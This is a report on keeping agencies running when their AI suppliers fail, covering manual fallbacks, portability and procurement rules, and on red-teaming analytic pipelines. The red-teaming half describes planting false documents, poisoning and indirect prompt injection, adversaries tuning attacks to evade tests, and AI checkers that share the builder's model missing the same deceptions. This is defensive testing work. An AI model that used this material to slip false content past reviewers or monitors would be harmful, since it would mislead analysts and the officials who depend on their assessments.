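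Using several models does not help if they all read the same bad translation. Suppose a driver in an intercepted conversation says "exercise" and the translation gets the word wrong. Adding another model would not correct the error, but a linguist who listened to the original intercept could.

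## Backup models, portable systems and manual fallback

A *fallback* is a prepared way to continue a task, by another system or by hand, when the main system is unavailable or suspect. One example is a linguist who can go back to the original recording. Whether a fallback works depends mostly on what the agency did while the main system was still running.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper about financial firms, classifies AI systems by what would happen without them. A system is *substitutable* if the firm could switch to another model in an acceptable time. It is *degradable* if a reduced service could continue by hand or with simpler software. It is *irreducible* if there is no workable alternative.

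A system can move from one class to another without itself changing. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces the fixed rules it used to monitor payments with a machine-learning model. If the firm keeps the rules up to date, the model is degradable, but if it scraps them, the model becomes irreducible. The Marine Corps faces the same choice with the manual reporting process that Maven replaced.

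### Four kinds of backup

The times in this table are rough and assume that the agency has prepared the backup in advance.

| Backup | Helps when | Doesn't help when | Main costs | Time to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier, already doing some of the work | The first supplier withdraws, pauses or has an outage | One fault or government order affects both | Integration, testing, reserved capacity | Minutes to hours |
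| Open-weight model on the agency's machines | An outside supplier or network fails | The agency's own servers fail, or the model has a backdoor | Hardware, engineers, weaker output | Minutes to hours |
| Rule-based tool | All the language models are down or suspect | The material doesn't match the rules | Keeping the rules current | Minutes |
| Trained people | The software is down or suspect | There is too much to read | Salaries and practice | The same day, at low volume |

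A second supplier is most useful if it handles part of the work every day, because staff then learn how each model tends to fail before they have to switch. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

If two services are each down 1% of the time and their outages are unrelated, both will be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from outages that affect both, that rises to about nine and a half hours. The backup also needs reserved capacity, because when a big supplier fails, its other customers will be looking for a replacement too.

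Open-weight models protect an agency against a supplier's decision or a foreign government's order to cut off access, because nobody outside the agency can switch them off, but they are weaker than the best closed models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its Intelligence Index, on its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Xiaomi said its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*.

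A gap of about 12 points on a general index doesn't show how much worse a model would be at sorting intercepts, and a backup only has to be good enough for the task. A bigger difficulty for the Pentagon is that Chinese companies developed all three of those open-weight models, so an American agency that won't use them has to choose from weaker models.

A rule-based tool follows instructions that a person wrote, such as "flag any report that mentions fuel within 50 kilometres of the border". It can't summarise a report or recognise that "the trucks came back full" concerns fuel. But it always gives the same result for the same input, and it can't obey a command hidden in a document because it doesn't interpret the text.

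People can take over when every system is suspect, provided there are enough of them and they have kept the skill. Shelby describes a firm that uses an AI assistant for first-line customer queries but keeps a staffed contact centre as its fallback. Managers may see that the centre is underused and cut it below the size the fallback requires.

An agency also has to know when to switch. An outage is obvious, but a decline in accuracy is harder to notice because the model keeps answering on time. Shelby recommends testing the model regularly on items with known answers and deciding beforehand what score counts as failure. Suppose a model normally gets 92% of such items right, and the agency gives it 50 a day and switches if it gets ten or more wrong. At its normal accuracy, the model would cause a false alarm about twice a year. If its accuracy fell to 75%, the test would have an 84% chance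 of catching the drop on the first day. The test would probably miss an adversary who corrupted only answers about one depot.

### The Pentagon's suppliers in 2026

An agency can have contracts with several AI companies and still have only one working model. The Pentagon had chosen Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI by July 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on its classified networks.

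The Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, signed more AI agreements after its dispute with Anthropic. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The first reports on 1 May left out Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which holds information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

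Not all of the deals were new. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agreement was the one it had announced in March. It was unclear whether the deals much changed Amazon's and Microsoft's existing work. The cost is also unclear. The department did not immediately answer Noury's question about financial terms (*Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, 2026).

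The eight companies are not interchangeable backups. Roslyn Layton, a consultant writing for Federal News Network, expects frontier models from OpenAI and Google, connectivity from SpaceX, computing hardware from Nvidia, open-weight models from Reflection, and large-scale deployment from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* instead describes Nvidia's agreement as centred on its open Nemotron models, and notes that Reflection had not yet released a model.

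If Google's model failed, Oracle's servers might run another company's model, but they could not replace the model themselves. A supplier of one layer of the system can also become a single point of failure for that layer. Two models from different companies would both stop if they ran in the same data centre and it failed.

GenAI.mil opened for unclassified work in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal was intended to offer models from several suppliers, but for almost nine months it had models from only one.

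Officials say that the arrangement prevents "AI vendor lock" and keeps the department flexible. Vincent reported that Emil Michael's main reason for wanting several models was performance, since the leading company can change every month and a sole supplier might fall behind. Layton adds that the department can compare suppliers and bargain with them, although she concedes that integration and coordination become harder. An agency could get all of these benefits and still be unable to switch a critical task to a backup on the day its main model fails.

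The new suppliers may also limit what the department can do. According to Newsmax's source, one company's agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and requires respect for constitutional rights. If several suppliers have similar limits, switching between them won't help when a limit blocks a task.

Users still lack much of what commercial customers have. One official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil offered no application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model, and he couldn't build agents or use the portal inside his email. Yet the War Department said in its statement that personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. The official may have meant agents that can act in other software,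 or his account may have lacked the feature.

These limits make staff less productive, but they also make the portal easier to replace. A person who pastes text into a chat window can move to another chatbot in a minute, whereas an office with 40 programs connected to one model has to test each one with the new model.

Companies that sell alternatives have benefited from the Anthropic dispute. Tyler Sweatt, whose company Second Front helps technology firms qualify for secure Pentagon networks, told Military Times of a "massive increase in demand". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open-source AI improves security, and Nvidia supplies such models. Both men may be right, but their companies stand to profit if the Pentagon decides it needs more redundancy.

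Layton also favours open-weight models because the government can inspect them. Inspection makes some tests possible, but nobody can yet use it to certify that a model has no backdoor.

### What makes a system portable

A system is portable if the agency can move its work to another model without rebuilding everything around the first one. Shelby recommends putting a common interface between the agency's programs and the model. When a program requests a three-line summary, for example, the interface converts the request into the current supplier's format and converts the answer back into the program's format. If the agency changes supplier, engineers rewrite the interface's connection to the supplier instead of every program, though they still have to check the results.

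The interface can become a single point of failure, so it needs a backup too. It also works best if programs avoid features that only one supplier offers, and those may be the features that staff like most. The military version of ChatGPT, for example, offers custom GPTs, which are saved set-ups for repeated jobs such as filling out travel forms. An office that keeps its instructions only in a custom GPT will have to reconstruct them when it moves to another system, but it can avoid much of that work by also keeping them as plain text in its own files.

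The agency should also keep its test sets outside the supplier's product. A test set is a collection of real tasks with answers agreed by experts, which the agency can use to measure how a change of model would affect accuracy. Suppose the old model gets 92% right and the new one 89% on separate random samples of 500 tasks. The margin of error on the three-point difference is about 3.6 points, so the new model may be no worse. With 5,000 tasks each, the margin falls to about 1.1 points and the loss is clear. Fewer tasks are usually needed if both models are given the same ones, but an agency can't assemble thousands of agreed answers in the week its supplier leaves.

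Data can be hard to move even if the agency owns it. A RAG system searches lists of numbers that an embedding model made from the archive, and a different embedding model generally can't use them. To switch models, the agency needs the original passages so it can convert them again. At 100 passages a second, converting an archive of 50 million would take almost six days. An agency that can't wait that long needs to keep a second index ready, built with the backup model.

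Certification is the slowest step in preparing a backup model. EdgeRunner AI, which sells AI to the military, told Military Times that it could get approval for Impact Level 6 within three months, compared with the usual 18 or more. Even three months is too long to wait during a war, so the agency has to certify its backup in advance. It also has to get updates to the model approved promptly, or the approved backup will be out of date.

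The contract should specify how much notice the supplier must give before it changes or withdraws a model, how long it will keep the old one running, and in what format it will hand over data, prompts and logs. It might also require the supplier to help the agency move to a replacement. No contract can guarantee service if a government orders the supplier to stop or the supplier finds that its model is dangerous, so these terms are most useful in a commercial dispute or a planned upgrade.

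### Rules for federal buyers and for banks

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, tells federal agencies to avoid costly dependence on a single vendor. Agencies should look for obstacles to switching when they test a product, and make sure that the components needed to run and monitor it remain available. The memorandum also recommends contract terms on knowledge transfer and on moving data and models, as JD Supra notes.

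But the memorandum exempts the intelligence community, as well as AI bought as part of a national security system, a category that includes systems for intelligence and military command. The CDC has to follow it when buying a chatbot, but the CIA doesn't, though intelligence agencies may have equivalent internal rules.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed more specific terms. An early draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required suppliers to offer the old and new versions of a model together before retiring the old one. The overlap was 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). An agency with 300 workflows would have to test 10 a day to finish in 30 days, or 20 a day to finish in 15.

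GSA published a revised version of the clause for comment on 17 June 2026, Holland & Knight reported. It keeps requirements on data portability and advance notice of material changes, according to PubKGroup (2026), and gives suppliers 72 hours to report an incident. The clause would apply to GSA's contracts, so it wouldn't by itself protect an agency that bought a model directly.

Financial regulators start from the services a firm provides rather than the products it buys. Shelby explains that British firms must identify their important services and set an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption they can accept, for each one. They must then map what each service depends on and show that they can stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties since January 2025, including resilience testing and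 management of outside suppliers.

Regulators can also ask every bank which models it depends on, which reveals shared dependence that a single bank can't see. A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure would threaten the financial system, which brings the supplier under the regulators' rules. Shelby expects big AI and cloud companies to be among those designated.

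The OMB memorandum and the financial rules would catch different mistakes. An agency could follow the memorandum, own all its data in open formats, and still have no system to process it on the day its supplier leaves. The financial rules would require that agency to show that its work could continue. A bank with a good manual fallback might stay within its tolerance for disruption for a week, but find that its contract gives it no right to take its data elsewhere.

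An intelligence agency could set its own tolerances, such as a maximum delay of four hours for reports about a possible attack and three days for a summary of foreign newspapers. Shelby argues that firms should set a limit for accuracy as well as for downtime. His framework is a proposal with invented examples, and no trial shows that it reduces losses. Setting a numerical limit is still useful because it gives the agency something to test.

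### Ten days without the tool

In a hypothetical example, a desk receives 1,000 reports a day and uses an AI system to process them all. Its staff can process only 150 a day by hand. If the system is down for ten days, the desk falls 850 reports behind each day and ends with 8,500 unread.

When the system returns, the desk can handle 1,100 reports a day. The usual 1,000 still arrive, which leaves room for 100 from the backlog, so clearing it takes 85 days:

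*days to clear = days without the system × (daily arrivals − daily manual capacity) ÷ daily spare capacity*

Each day without the system takes eight and a half days to make up. The next table shows the effect of changing one part of the plan at a time.

| Plan | Backlog after ten days | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|
| Original desk | 8,500 | 85 |
| Staff can handle 300 a day by hand | 7,000 | 70 |
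| Desk has spare capacity of 200 a day | 8,500 | 42.5 |
| Backup lets the desk handle 600 a day from the second day | 4,450 | 44.5 |
| Desk closes half the backlog unread | 4,250 | 42.5 |

Doubling spare capacity shortens recovery much more than doubling manual capacity. An agency that buys just enough computing power for an ordinary day will recover very slowly, even if its staff coped well during the outage.

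But which reports go unread matters more than how many. Suppose 50 of each day's 1,000 reports are urgent. If staff pick 150 at random, they will read seven or eight urgent ones. If a rule-based tool flags 120 reports that include 45 of the urgent ones, staff can read all 120 and still have time for 30 others. They would miss about five urgent reports a day instead of more than 42.

The desk should choose the other 30 at random from the reports the tool didn't flag. If the tool is working as expected, those will contain only one or two urgent reports over the ten days. If it is catching just half the urgent ones, they will contain eight or nine, and the desk will know it has to change the rules. Random reading also makes it riskier for an adversary to avoid the flagged words.

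The desk needs a different triage rule once the AI system is back. If the desk takes reports in order of arrival, each new one will at first wait nearly eight days behind the backlog. It is better for the desk to handle new reports first and use spare capacity for the backlog, starting with anything the rules flag. Someone also has to decide in advance which reports to close unread. A warning about a convoy due last Tuesday may no longer matter, but a source's note about where the tankers were going might still explain the depot's purpose.

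### Drills

Shelby argues that a written fallback plan counts as a control only if the agency staffs it, keeps the necessary skills and practises it. He calls a manual process that nobody can still perform a "fictional" fallback. A drill shows whether the desk's figure of 150 reports a day is accurate or a guess made before half the staff joined.

A one-day manual drill for the whole desk would leave 850 reports unread, which would take eight and a half days to clear. If only a tenth of the desk worked by hand, that group would handle 15 reports instead of 100, and the desk's spare capacity could clear the other 85 the next day. Drilling a different tenth each week would let everyone practise once every ten weeks without creating a lasting backlog.

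Small drills can miss problems that appear only when everyone switches to backups at the same time. The backup model may be too slow for the whole desk, or there may be only two linguists for work that needs six. An occasional full drill would reveal these problems. It should preferably be held in a quiet week, with a senior officer ready to stop it.

A useful drill records how many reports staff handled, how many planted urgent ones they found, and how long they took to start. It also tests the decision to switch. If only one official can authorise the backup and she is on a plane, a model that could take over in five minutes may sit idle for nine hours. Staff should also practise switching back, because if both systems accepted changes during the outage, they may hold different versions of the same file.

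### Is redundancy worth the cost?

A backup costs money every year and may never be needed, and an agency with enough notice can sometimes buy one after the trouble starts. The Pentagon, for example, kept Claude running for months while engineers built the replacement. But an agency can't count on having that time, because an outage or a supplier's safety pause may come without notice.

The extra cost also depends on how the agency uses the second model. Sending it a tenth of the ordinary work shifts some spending from one model to the other, whereas running every request through both roughly doubles usage. The main additional expense is integration and testing. If checking a workflow on a second model takes two days, an agency with 200 workflows needs 400 days of staff time. If only 20 are critical, checking those takes 40 days.

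Shelby recommends light controls where a failure would do little harm and an alternative exists, and regular rehearsals where the service is critical. This answers much of the complaint that redundancy slows adoption, because an office would not have to certify a second model for minor tasks such as summarising canteen menus. Tools can become critical gradually, so the agency has to review how it classifies them. Alla Valente of Forrester, a firm that sells advice to technology buyers, told IT Brew that organisations should work out these dependencies before they lose a supplier.

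The security objection is harder to answer because each additional system has its own passwords, updates and staff, and possibly its own copy of the archive. If an intruder has a 2% chance a year of getting into each system, and the chances are independent, three systems give a 5.9% chance of at least one break-in a year. If all three hold the archive, a break-in at any of them could expose it, even though the agency needs only one working system to maintain service.

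An agency can reduce this risk by giving the backup only the documents needed for critical tasks and by limiting what the backup can send out. It can also start with measures that need no second supplier, such as triage rules, plain-text copies of prompts, test sets and small drills. The desk still could not read all 1,000 reports on the day its model fails, but these measures would help it choose which 150 to read.

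## Testing the whole analytic pipeline with red teams

An outage drill shows whether staff can work without their AI system, but not whether they would notice a false answer from a system that is running normally. To test that, an agency can authorise a *red team* to play the adversary, feed the system false material and record what happens to that material.

### Three practices that share a name

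Some red teams attack a model by sending it inputs designed to make it answer a request it should refuse, reveal its instructions or give a wrong answer. They then report how often they succeed.

Other red teams attack the pipeline around the model. They may target the translation software, the search index, the way a draft displays its sources, or a reviewer's habit of approving everything late in the day.

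Intelligence agencies also use "red-teaming" to mean challenging an analyst's judgment, an older practice that doesn't involve attacking software. In *devil's advocacy*, a colleague argues against the draft's conclusion as strongly as the evidence allows. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, describes the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, in which the analyst lists the plausible explanations, marks which evidence contradicts each one, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

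An analytic pipeline can be easy to fool even if its model resists every attack. For example, a false web page saying that tankers at a border depot are there for the harvest contains no harmful instructions. A model that summarises the page accurately is working as intended, but the resulting assessment is still wrong. Other parts of the pipeline can also correct the model's errors, as when a linguist fixes a bad translation before anyone relies on it.

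Even without an adversary, the way an agency tests a model can change the result completely. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) compares two tests of cyber-security knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o got 91.25% right, while 30 human experts averaged 72.24%. The other test copied the work of threat analysts, who sort incoming material, search more deeply and write a report. No model in that test described complex hacking groups or wrote reports to a standard analysts would accept. Newer models may do better on both tests, but an agency that had seen only the multiple-choice scores would have bought the tool with far too much confidence.

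Even if the pipeline rejects false documents, the judgment can still be wrong, because an analyst can misread true evidence. A formal challenge to the judgment can also fail if the pipeline has already let in false evidence. Suppose one report contradicts the explanation that the tankers are preparing for an attack, and three contradict the harvest explanation. An adversary then plants three web pages that make an attack look unlikely. The count is now four against an attack and three against the harvest, so an analyst who applies Heuer's method correctly will prefer the harvest. Heuer also advised analysts to ask how their conclusion would change if a critical item were misleading, which helps if the analyst suspects the three pages, but a devil's advocate who searches with the same system will find the same pages.

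### An exercise on the fuel depot

A pipeline exercise starts with the team choosing a decision to protect, such as whether to warn a minister that the neighbouring state is preparing to attack, and writing down what would count as failure. Failure might be any planted item that causes the assessment to describe the tankers as routine, or that moves the stated chance of an attack by 20 percentage points. If nobody agrees on this beforehand, the office that runs the pipeline will argue afterwards that a false sentence in the assessment didn't matter.

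The team then states what the adversary knows and can reach. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides terms for this. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers poisoned data, inputs that evade a detector, attempts to extract private information, and indirect prompt injection. For the depot, the team might assume an adversary who can post on public websites but can't touch the classified archive. A good result would then not show whether the pipeline can withstand a contractor who can add files to that archive.

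Next, the team makes a controlled copy of the system and its archive, cut off from live reporting, and plants false items in it. The team records each one in a register kept outside the copy, because a visible mark in the document would reveal it to the model or the analyst. The team also includes some items that are surprising but true, because an analyst who distrusts everything would do well on a test with only false items.

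The team follows every item through the pipeline and records who caught it and when. This table shows part of an invented log.

| Planted item | Search | Model's draft | Analyst | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False harvest notice | Retrieved | Used | Accepted | Caught after two days |
| False rail timetable | Retrieved | Left out | – | – |
| False intercept | Retrieved | Used | Caught after 40 minutes | – |
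| True but surprising embassy report | Retrieved | Used | Rejected | – |

The reviewer caught the harvest notice after two days, which is too late if the minister wanted an answer the next morning. Nobody caught the rail timetable. The model happened to leave it out, but might use it tomorrow in answer to a slightly different question. The analyst's rejection of the embassy report is also an error, and possibly the most serious one in the table.

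Finally, someone repairs the weakness and the team repeats the test. If the analyst accepted the harvest notice because the draft didn't show that only one website carried it, the repair is to change the display. The team needs new items because staff will remember the old ones, but it should keep a few old ones to check that later changes haven't undone the repair.

Planting known faults already works well in software security. In the final of DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems searched real open-source programs into which the organisers had put 63 flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the systems found 54 (86%) and produced accepted patches for 68%. They also found 18 real flaws that were previously unknown. The organisers could calculate the 86% only because they knew how many flaws they had planted. An agency that counts only the errors its staff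 report doesn't know the total, so it can't calculate what share they catch.

### How much gets through each stage

Suppose the search retrieves half of the planted items, the model uses 60% of those in a draft, the analyst accepts 40% of what she sees, and the reviewer passes half of the rest. The share that reaches the finished assessment is:

*0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%*

The agency then replaces its human reviewer with a program that runs on the same model that wrote the draft. If the program passes 90% of the false items that reach it, the share that gets through all four stages rises to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 10.8%, although the agency's chart still shows the same number of stages.

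The team has to measure each rate on items that got past the earlier stages. Testing the stages separately and multiplying the results usually underestimates the share of items that get past all of them, because items that fool one person tend to fool the next. Say half of the planted items are crude and half are polished. The analyst accepts 10% of the crude ones and 70% of the polished ones, which averages 40%. The reviewer passes 20% and 80%, which averages 50%. Multiplying the averages suggests that 20% of items get past both people. In fact, 2% of the crude items and 56% of the polished ones do, or 29% overall.

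Ghanem gives the general rule for a system that produces flaws and a tester that looks for them, and it applies to any two stages:

*chance that both fail = average failure rate of one × average failure rate of the other + covariance*

The covariance is positive when the same items are hard for both. In the example it is 9 percentage points, the difference between 29% and 20%.

Too few items reach the end when the team follows them through the stages in order. Of 200 planted items, about 100 would get past the search, 60 past the model and 24 past the analyst. If the reviewer passes 12 of those 24, his estimated pass rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 69%. The team could give the reviewer 100 drafts that already contain false items, which would narrow the interval to about 40% to 60%. The team should use items that analysts accepted in earlier rounds. Otherwise,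 many will be crude items that would never normally reach the reviewer, and his results will look too good.

### How many trials are enough

If 5% of false items get through a pipeline, the chance that it catches all of *n* randomly chosen false items is 0.95 to the power of *n*. For 59 items, this is 4.8%. An agency that runs 59 trials, each with one false item, and catches every item can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such items get through. To show that fewer than 1% get through, it needs 299 trials without a miss, and for 0.1% it needs 2,995. If one item gets through, the agency can still show that the rate is below 5%, but it needs 93 trials in total.

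The test is also hard to pass. A pipeline that lets through only 1% of false items, well within the limit, still has a 45% chance of missing at least one in 59 trials and failing. An agency should decide before it starts how many trials to run and what it will do about a miss. Otherwise it will be tempted to keep testing until it gets 59 clean trials in a row.

All of this assumes that the adversary picks his false items the same way the team did, at random from the same collection. An adversary who can practise won't do that. Suppose the collection includes 50 equally common kinds of false item, and the pipeline stops 49 of them every time but never stops a forged grain-export permit. A random test of 59 items has a 30% chance of including no forged permits. The agency would then conclude that fewer than 5% of false items get through, which is correct on average, since the true figure is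 2%. But an adversary who has discovered that forged permits get through will use nothing else and succeed every time.

He can also keep trying. If each false item independently has a 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts give him better than even odds that at least one will.

A better test lets the red team adapt as well. After each failure, its members see whatever a real adversary could see, change the item and try again. The result is the number of attempts or days they took to succeed, and it has no confidence interval. If a skilled team fails for three weeks, that is encouraging, but another team might have thought of the permit on the first morning. The agency still needs the random trials, because they show whether a repair has made any difference to ordinary false items.

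Ghanem adds that an adversary who learns which items a test uses can prepare against them, so the agency should keep the items secret and change them regularly. The pipeline's developers can also make the test less reliable unintentionally, by tuning the system until it catches the previous year's items.

### Testers who use the builder's model

Red teams increasingly use AI models to write their test items and judge the results. If the pipeline runs on the same model, or one trained on similar data, the tests may miss the same deceptions that the pipeline misses. Writing about computer code, Ghanem argues that a model doesn't classify the kinds of flaws it tends to produce as mistakes, so it is also less likely to detect them or write tests for them.

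He proposes measuring the problem with a *coincident-failure ratio*, which is a checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 means the builder and checker fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. Suppose the checking program from the earlier example passes 90% of false claims in drafts by its own model but only 50% of comparable false claims that people wrote. The ratio is then 1.8, which accounts for the whole rise from 6% to 10.8%.

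An agency can't work out this ratio from an organisation chart. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, defines an independent tester as one that is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. A contractor could meet all three conditions and still license the same model as the agency it tests. Ghanem wants testers to measure independence for each pair of builder and checker, and again whenever either changes its model.

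The most independent checker may be a simple program that compares every quotation in a draft with the passage it cites. The program doesn't rely on a language model's judgment of what is plausible, and it will catch every invented quotation. But it will also approve an accurate quotation from a forged permit, and it can't detect that the minister asked about an attack this month when the real danger is next spring. Ghanem leaves that kind of question, about what the system is supposed to achieve, to the people responsible for the requirement.

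Human reviewers aren't automatically independent of the tool either, especially if they see its answer before forming their own. Ghanem suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule it. If a tool is wrong in 4% of cases and a reviewer has approved 500 of its drafts in a row, the reviewer has almost certainly let some errors through.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* contains no new experiment. Its central claim, that systems with a shared model fail together when they build, defend and test software, is still a hypothesis, though correlated errors measured between pairs of models lend it some support. How the claim applies to planted documents is less certain. If the same model writes the false items and runs the pipeline, the test might be too easy, because the model fails to produce the tricks it can't detect. The test might also be harder, since models tend to rate their own writing highly.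 A sensible red team would use items written by people and by several unrelated models, and compare how many from each source get through.

Automated attackers can also look stronger than they are. The winner of DARPA's first all-machine hacking contest in 2016 then competed against human teams and came last. Machines have improved a lot since then, as the 2025 results show, but an all-software red team still needs to be checked against one that includes people.

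### SABER and the battlefield pipeline

The most detailed public plan for testing whole AI pipelines is DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme. DARPA's announcement, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), explains that researchers have mostly tested attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model, so their results may not reflect military operations. The programme page, *SABER*, concludes that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

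Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER programme, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on the problem has been "overly focused on the model". His presentation to possible contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), marks eight places where an adversary could interfere, including the surroundings a system learns from, its sensors, the link from sensor to database, the database, the model itself and the data feed it uses in the field. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team will receive different amounts of information about the system it attacks, to show how much an adversary's access matters.

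SABER plans one nine-month exercise on a self-driving ground vehicle and another on a drone. Each includes four experiments, which makes it possible to see whether the red team is improving. Bastian scores the team's effectiveness, *R*, like this:

*R = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)*

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. After a baseline experiment, the targets for *R* are increases of 10%, 20% and 40%.

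Suppose a vehicle normally averages 10 kilometres an hour and the red team slows it to 6, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* and *C* are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, *R* is about 1.88. To raise *R* by 20% through damage alone, the team would have to slow the vehicle to about 3.3 kilometres an hour. Working faster or more cheaply could raise it just as much with no extra damage. Rewarding speed and low cost is reasonable for SABER's purpose, because a cheap, quick attack is a bigger threat than an expensive one. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more harmful attack, so anyone using the results should ask for the three parts separately.

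An intelligence agency could copy this design, with its repeated rounds, stated levels of access and separate measures of damage and effort. But it can't rely on SABER's results, because the exercises cover vehicles and drones that use AI to recognise their surroundings, not language models or analysts. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming large language models and working on safeguards, techniques and tools. Neither effort covers the whole of a system in which a language model reads an archive and an analyst signs the answer.

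Only contract awards have become public so far. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026, so some of the work may run into 2028.

### Language models in military medicine

DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) describes a pilot by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, in which more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts volunteered to look for faults in three well-known language models. They used invented patients to test the models on two realistic tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported more than 800 possible weaknesses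 and biases, including some related to patients' demographics.

Having the tool's likely users attack it was a good choice, since a doctor will notice a dangerous summary that a software engineer would approve. But the 800 findings, about four per participant, don't give a failure rate. Nobody outside the department can tell how many conversations produced them, how many people reported the same fault, or how many of the errors a busy clinician would have caught. The exercise also examined only the models' answers, not how those answers affected patients' treatment.

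The office planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, along with a playbook for other parts of the department. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the department to go further by running its own tests instead of depending on suppliers or one-off evaluations, red-teaming systems before deploying them, and continuing to test them after buying them.

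### Tools for open-source intelligence

Tools that gather intelligence from public sources are the most exposed to planted material, but researchers have hardly tested them against it. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found that developers had evaluated AI agents for this work only under benign conditions, assuming the input was genuine. Several of these agents collect from open channels where an adversary could post.

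An experiment in the survey shows why that assumption is unsafe. Researchers used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write false reports about cyber threats. Ten professional threat hunters judged the false reports genuine about as often as real ones. Software also extracted the false claims and added them to a database that other tools could search. The comparison is rough because only ten people took part, but later models write far more convincingly than GPT-2.

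The survey found a similar gap for hallucinations, which are claims a model makes up without any adversary's involvement. More than 20 of the studies named them as a concern, but only one measured how often they reached the output of a complete open-source intelligence system. That study reported a rate of 4%, using a carefully prepared private collection that nobody else can check, and the system failed to finish 11% of its tasks. Palmieri and colleagues treat the 4% as a best case. They also found that most studies concern collection and analysis, with little on verification and reporting, the last stages at which an agency can stop a false item.

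The researchers chose the 74 studies partly by expert judgment, so they may have missed some adversarial tests. Agencies may also have run others in secret. The methods exist, since other teams have attacked general research agents with text planted in web pages.

### What the analytic standards can check

American intelligence analysts already work under written rules. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires them to describe how good and credible their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also defines probability words, so "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance.

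A red team can use these rules to score a draft that contains a planted item, checking whether the draft discloses that the harvest story came from a single website and whether it mentions any other explanation. But a language model can easily produce the right form, writing "a source of unknown reliability reports" before a false claim as readily as before a true one. If the agency uses AI to compare drafts with the standards, as the CIA plans to, planted items would show whether the drafts that pass are more accurate.

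An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards for sourcing and confidence "were built for human workflows" and need deliberate redesign. It lists questions it credits to Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, such as how to validate AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence a machine's conclusion deserves. Planted items can help answer the question about confidence. If a system labels 100 claims "likely" and the team knows that only 40 are true, the label is wrong by the directive's definition, whatever reasons the system gives.

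### Cost, secrecy and findings that nobody acts on

The trials mainly take up staff time. If an analyst and a reviewer together spend three hours on each assessment, 59 trials take 177 hours and 299 take 897, or more than 22 working weeks for one person. The team can save time by running the search and the model first and showing people only the items that reach a draft. At the rates used earlier, about 18 of 59 would. But staff who received 18 bad drafts in a row would soon realize they were being tested, and adding two clean drafts for every bad one brings the total to 162 hours. The agency saves much time only if the clean drafts are real work that staff had to do anyway.

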